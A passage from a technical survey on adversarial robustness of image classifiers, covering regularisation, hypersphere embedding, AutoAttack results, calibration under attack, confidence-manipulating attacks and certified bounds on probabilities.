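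An L2 penalty can make a linear classifier more robust even when the training labels are clean. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) trained linear classifiers on attacked data and reduced the penalty well past the point where the classifiers fitted every attacked training example. Robust accuracy on new data got substantially worse. Long training without a penalty leads to the widest margin around the attacked training examples, but in this setting a classifier with a narrower training margin did better on new attacked examples.

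Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, tried to reduce robust overfitting by smoothing both logits and weights. They smoothed the logits by distilling from networks trained earlier, and the weights by averaging them over different points in training. A large update from a single batch changes this average less than it changes the current weights, but averaging does not necessarily make the weights smaller.

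They report better results on five datasets, with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and single-step training. The full method combines both kinds of smoothing, so its overall gain cannot be credited to softer outputs alone. The test command in their published code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting*, runs PGD with 20 steps. They also checked for gradient masking with transfer attacks, which cannot rule it out.

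### Normalised last layers

Hypersphere embedding removes length from the last layer. It scales the feature vector f and each class's weight vector w_k to length 1, so that the logit depends only on the angle θ_k between them:

z_k = s · cos θ_k,

where s is a fixed scale. Training can no longer lower the loss by making features or weights longer, and an attacker can no longer raise it by making the features shorter. Both have to change the angles. The largest possible logit margin is 2s, which limits the network's confidence, but the probabilities do not return to 1/K for features far from the training data.

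Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, added this layer to five kinds of adversarial training and reported consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Croce and colleagues list the paper's CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-34-20, at 53.74%. In the *Bag of Tricks* experiments, an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same design scored 53.26%, and TRADES with the stronger weight decay scored 54.39%. These networks differ in more than the last layer, so the half-point lead over ordinary adversarial training is only a rough guide to the layer's effect.

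A follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023), adds two penalties based on the angles because existing adversarial-training losses do not use these angles.

### How much each setting adds

The next table gives the changes in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 0.00% for an undefended network and the hypersphere score come from RobustBench, and all other figures come from the *Bag of Tricks* experiments. The first two rows cover the wide ResNets.

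| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training instead of ordinary training | 46.4 to 53.3 |
| TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001 | 5.7 to 5.8 |
| Weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002 | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | −0.3 to 0.8 |
| Hypersphere embedding (rough comparison) | 0.5 |

Weight decay matters more than the choice between TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. Comparisons between methods from different papers are therefore unreliable unless both used the same decay. (Faster forms of adversarial training gained less from it, between 1.1 and 1.4 points.)

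Gains measured only with PGD do not belong in the table, including the 6.5-point improvement that Xuan and colleagues reported from raising the temperature on clean images during adversarial training. PGD can mislead even with adversarial training. When Pang and colleagues shortened some of the training attacks for ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by between 1.9 and 2.6 points.

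The highest scores on RobustBench come much more from data and network size than from changes to the loss. WRN-70-16, a larger wide ResNet, scored 57.14% in a 2020 version trained without extra data and 70.69% in a 2023 version trained with images from a better diffusion model. A 2023 network trained with a modified Kullback-Leibler term scored 67.73%, against 67.31% for another network of the same design. Neither comparison isolates a single change.

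These high scores are probably not an artefact of AutoAttack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested leading RobustBench networks with BETA, a separate 30-step attack, and got almost the same accuracies.

### Soft outputs as a result of robust training

Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, found that robust networks tend to produce less extreme probabilities than ordinary ones, and that the robust networks' confidence matches their accuracy more closely. This does not mean that the less extreme probabilities made the networks robust.

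Adversarial training produces soft outputs because some attacks succeed, and confident errors add heavily to the loss. Suppose a two-class network gets three of four attacked images right and one wrong, all with logit margins of the same size m. The average loss is lowest when m is ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives the predicted class a probability of 0.75. Larger logits would raise the loss without changing any prediction.

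TRADES can lower its loss in the same way. If the network divides all its logits by 4, the attack on the cat picture still ends exactly on the boundary, but the divergence drops from 0.32 to 0.023. The clean loss rises from 0.17 to 0.73, but with β = 6 the total loss falls from 2.08 to 0.87. The probabilities are softer and more stable, but the picture is no further from the boundary.

Softness could still matter *during* training by changing which weights the network learns. Wu and colleagues argue that labels assigning the correct class a probability of 1 are too confident for attacked images and cause robust overfitting. They therefore train with softer targets.

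Label smoothing tests a simple version of this idea, because it softens the targets and leaves the rest of adversarial training unchanged. Its best gain under AutoAttack was 0.8 points. Fixed smoothing accounts for very little of the robustness that adversarial training provides, though targets that vary from image to image, as in Wu and colleagues' method, may contribute more.

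## Predicted probabilities under attack

An attack can make a classifier confident in the wrong label. Most defences aim only to keep the label right. A conservative output layer might still be useful when the label is wrong, because a system can pass uncertain cases to a person. This works only if an attacker who knows that rule cannot make the classifier confident in the wrong label.

### Calibration and rejection

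A classifier's confidence is the probability of its predicted label. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin.

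Suppose a classifier labels ten medical scans as healthy or diseased. Five predictions have a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are correct. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and three are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average here, is 0.05.

If the hospital sends every scan with a confidence below 0.7 to a doctor, the classifier decides five of the ten scans and gets one wrong. The doctor may catch the other two errors. The classifier's coverage, the share of cases it decides, is 50%. Its selective risk, the error rate on those cases, is 20%, compared with 30% if it decided every case.

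A low ECE does not guarantee that a threshold will help. If all ten scans had a confidence of 0.7, the ECE would be 0, but no threshold could separate the errors from the correct labels. Rejection works only if errors tend to have lower confidence than correct labels. With two classes, changing the temperature after training can lower the ECE, but it doesn't change the order of the scans by confidence, so at a given coverage the doctor would see the same scans as before.

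### Confidence on misclassified digits

Under an extreme FGSM attack on MNIST, softRmax gave misclassified digits roughly chance-level confidence, while softmax gave them a confidence of 1. When Wang and Loog weakened the attack, softRmax still gave its errors lower confidence than softmax did. They conclude that a softRmax network under attack makes its errors with low confidence.

FGSM is a poor test of this claim because it is designed to raise the loss of the correct class, not the probability of a wrong one. With softmax, raising one usually raises the other, but with softRmax an attack can also raise the loss by driving the logits into the tail. For ten classes, the loss there is close to ln 10, or 2.3. The loss is much higher near the unit vector of a wrong class, where that class has a probability close to 1, so an attack that maximised the softRmax loss would end in a confident error.

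An attacker can aim for such an error directly by choosing a wrong class t and minimising ‖z − e_t‖², where z is the logit vector and e_t is the unit vector of class t. Reducing this distance moves the logits towards e_t from any starting point, including the tail. With ten classes, the logits must come within about 0.16 of e_t to give class t a probability of 0.9.

Causing a confident error takes a larger perturbation than just changing the label. In a linear layer, moving the logits from the correct class's unit vector to another class's unit vector, e_t, takes at least twice the smallest perturbation that changes the label, because the halfway point already lies on the decision boundary. The ratio could be lower in a deep network. In tests of error-correcting codes on CIFAR-10, perturbations about 40% larger were enough to turn uncertain errors into confident ones.

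Wang and Loog found low confidence under FGSM, but they did not try to produce confident errors. For their targeted attacks, they report only accuracy, and the loss they used tends to push images into the tail. Their results therefore don't show how confident the errors would be under an attack designed to raise confidence.

### Training confidence to fall

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed both their training and their tests around an attacker who wants confident errors. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels. For the other half, PGD looks for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the highest possible probability. The network then learns to give the attacked image these probabilities:

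target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^10.

Here ‖δ‖ is the maximum norm of the perturbation and ε is its limit. With ten classes, the correct class's target is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 when the perturbation is a tenth of the limit, and 0.101 when it is half the limit. This is label smoothing that gets stronger as the perturbation grows.

Stutz and colleagues expected the network to continue this pattern beyond the limit and for other kinds of perturbation. They argue that confident predictions are hard to extrapolate meaningfully, whereas equal probabilities make sense almost anywhere between or beyond the classes.

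The method also avoids a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose the only possible inputs are 0 and ε, they belong to different classes, and 70% of the data lies at 0. An attacker can turn either input into the other, so ordinary adversarial training pushes the classifier toward both labels at both points, and the classifier misclassifies at least 30% of the data. Confidence-calibrated training uses equal class probabilities as the target for attacked inputs, so the clean examples determine the label at each point and the error can be 0.

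To test the method, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 99% of correctly classified clean images. They ran up to seven attacks for each type of perturbation, several with many random starts, and kept the most confident error for each image. The table gives the percentage of errors on CIFAR-10 after thresholding. Both kinds of adversarial training used half clean and half attacked images, with a maximum-norm limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

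| Attack and limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Maximum norm, 0.03 | 100 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Maximum norm, 0.06 | 100 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Euclidean norm, 2 | 100 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Sum of absolute changes, 24 | 100 | 98.4 | 58.8 |

Confidence-calibrated training did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used to train both, but far better against the two kinds of perturbation absent from their training. Before thresholding, it misclassified 10.1% of clean images, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for adversarial training. On photographs of house numbers, it also did better against the attack used in training, with an error rate of 39.1% compared with 56.0% for adversarial training. A larger TRADES network had an error rate of only 43.5% on CIFAR-10 at 0.03, but 70.9% under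 the Euclidean attack.

In another test, an attacker altered images of random noise to raise the network's confidence. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 83.3% of the altered images and the adversarially trained one 75.0%, while the confidence-calibrated network accepted none. This is better evidence of low confidence on unfamiliar inputs than Wang and Loog's FGSM result, because the attacker was trying to make the network confident.

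The robust error rates may still be too low. On the house numbers, the most successful single attack run gave an error rate of 23.6%, and all runs combined gave 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. When success depends this much on the starting point and the type of attack, a longer search could well find more errors.

In these error rates, Stutz and colleagues also do not count an error when an attack pushes a correctly classified image below the threshold. An attacker could still do harm this way by overloading the people who check rejected cases. The training makes this easier because it is meant to make confidence collapse well within the perturbation limit.

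### Underconfidence after adversarial training

Wu, Wang and Chen found that ordinary adversarial training also makes probabilities less extreme. But this does not always improve calibration. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Emde, Pinto and colleagues measured the ECE of ordinary and adversarially trained networks before and after attacks that change the confidence but not the label. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the ECE in percent, with maximum-norm limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

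| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the true class's probability | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Lower the predicted class's probability | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class's probability | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |

Without an attack, the adversarially trained networks were worse calibrated than the others. Raising the confidence of their predictions reduced the ECE from 20.69% to 11.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.03% to 0.91% on ImageNet, so they must have been underconfident on clean images. This is expected, because they were trained on attacked images, which networks misclassify more often than clean ones. With a fixed confidence threshold, an underconfident classifier sends human reviewers many cases that it would have classified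 correctly.

Attacks changed the ECE of the adversarially trained networks much less than that of the ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the most damaging attack in the table raised it by 4.5 points, compared with 43.5 points for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network's ECE was higher before any attack than the ordinary network's was under the worst of these attacks.

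### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker can make rejection useless without changing any predicted label. In the example with ten scans, suppose the attacker lowers the confidence of the seven correct predictions to 0.51 and raises that of the three errors to 0.99. Accuracy stays at 70%, but the ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.64. With the threshold at 0.7, the classifier decides only the three scans it gets wrong and passes the other seven to the doctor.

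Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack that changes a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. It resembles FGSM but uses the gradient of the confidence, lowering confidence if the predicted label is correct and raising it if the label is wrong. If a step would change the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. The attacker needs to know the true labels or have a good guess, such as the output of another accurate network.

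Images only have to move within their own class's region, so very small perturbations are enough. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by averaging the selective risk over all coverage levels. This average measures how well the confidence separates errors from correct labels. The table gives it for networks trained on ImageNet, with lower values being better. The attacker can use the network's gradients.

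| Network | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.570 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, averaged | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |

The larger limit is only 1.3/255. At EfficientNet-B0's accuracy of 77.67%, the worst possible average is 0.558, which occurs when every wrong prediction has higher confidence than every correct one. The attack almost reached this value. If a user had accepted only the 20% most confident predictions, nearly all of them would have been wrong.

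In Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments, the adversarially trained network had half the average risk of the ordinary one at the smaller limit, but no advantage at the larger limit. Averaging ten networks produced a similar pattern. They conclude that adversarial training brings no significant gain, though their figures are a little more favourable than that. They suggest that training on smaller perturbations, or on their own attack, might work better.

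The attack also works without the target's gradients. With ten ResNet-50 networks as substitutes and ε = 0.005, it raised the average risk of EfficientNet-B0 to 0.185. On CIFAR-10, a white-box attack also raised the error rate of one version of SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to refuse an answer, from 0.67% to 8.29% on the images it accepted.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) adapted Square Attack and PGD to the same purpose. Their most damaging version lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones, as in the example with the scans. They show that the ECE under this attack can reach at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. For the scans, this limit is 1 − 0.7/2 = 0.65.

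On CIFAR-100, their version of Square Attack raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 0.052 to 0.606, with an average of 73 queries per image. Raising the confidence of every prediction increased the ECE only to 0.124, since 88% of the predicted labels were correct anyway. For images with a confidence of about 0.9, raising it by ten points also took more queries, an average of 36.5 compared with 8.5 for lowering it by the same amount.

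These attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones, and monitoring accuracy would not reveal them. One detector scored 100 at separating clean images from those altered by the normal Square Attack, on a scale where guessing scores 50, but only 71.6 on the confidence attack.

One of Obadinma and colleagues' own defences performed best overall in their tests. It moves low confidences into a higher, narrower range, and it reduced the ECE after the attack on CIFAR-100 to 0.218. The method assumes that the classifier is usually right, so it mostly undoes the attacker's reduction of confidence. But it appears to keep the predictions in the same order of confidence. If so, errors that ranked above correct predictions still do, and a confidence threshold separates the two no better than before.

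A softRmax network would probably be easy to attack in this way. An ordinary gradient attack that drives an image into the tail lowers the confidence without changing the label. Such an image counts towards robust accuracy, but any reasonable confidence threshold would reject it.

### Guarantees for the probabilities

If a verifier can prove that each logit stays within a known range under attack, it can also bound the probabilities. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, start from a simple bound. A class's probability is lowest when its own logit is at the bottom of its range and all the others are at the top, and highest in the opposite case. If the cat picture's logits of 4, 2 and 1 can each move by up to 0.5, the probability of cat stays between 0.67 and 0.94.

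These limits are loose when a score depends on several probabilities, because the probabilities cannot all reach their extremes at once. Wei and colleagues therefore derive convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds that vary with the logits, so standard optimisation methods can search for the worst case without getting stuck at a local optimum. They prove that their first set of bounds is at least as tight as earlier linear ones. A second set, based on the logarithm of the softmax formula, gives tighter upper bounds than the first, by about a factor of two in their numerical tests. They used the bounds to verify the uncertainty scores of ensembles.

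Similar reasoning gives a lower bound on the perturbation needed to cause a confident error under softRmax. Suppose a clean image's logits lie exactly at the correct class's unit vector, and the network has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant L. No perturbation shorter than 0.71/L can then change the label. For a wrong class to reach a probability of 0.9 with ten classes, the logits must move a distance of at least 1.24, which requires a perturbation of at least 1.24/L, a bound 75% larger than the one for changing the label.

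For a softmax network with a logit margin of 10, perturbations smaller than 7.1/L cannot change the predicted label. A wrong class needs a logit lead of at least ln 9, or about 2.2, to reach a probability of 0.9, so errors that confident are ruled out up to 8.6/L, which is only 22% larger. SoftRmax can therefore have a wider range of perturbation sizes at which errors are possible but confident errors are not. The absolute radii of the two networks cannot be compared without knowing L for each, and the guarantee has little practical use if L is large.

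Emde and colleagues extend guarantees from single predictions to the calibration of a whole test set. They start from a classifier with randomised smoothing, which can certify the label and also lower and upper limits on the confidence. Among other measures, they certify the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for an error. The worst case is easy to find because it occurs when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence within its limits and every error has the highest.

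The worst case for the ECE can differ from the worst case for the Brier score. Suppose one correct prediction and one error fall in the same bin, and an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.55 and 0.75. The Brier score is highest when the correct prediction has confidence 0.55 and the error has 0.75. The average confidence is 0.65, which is 0.15 above the accuracy of 0.5. Raising both confidences to 0.75 increases this gap to 0.25.

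Finding the worst ECE therefore means choosing both a bin and a confidence for each prediction. Emde and colleagues turn this into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both yes-or-no and continuous variables, and solve it approximately. The solver may miss the worst case and give a value that is too low, so the result is an estimate and not a strict guarantee like the limit on the Brier score. They also used the worst cases as training examples and report that this can improve certified calibration.
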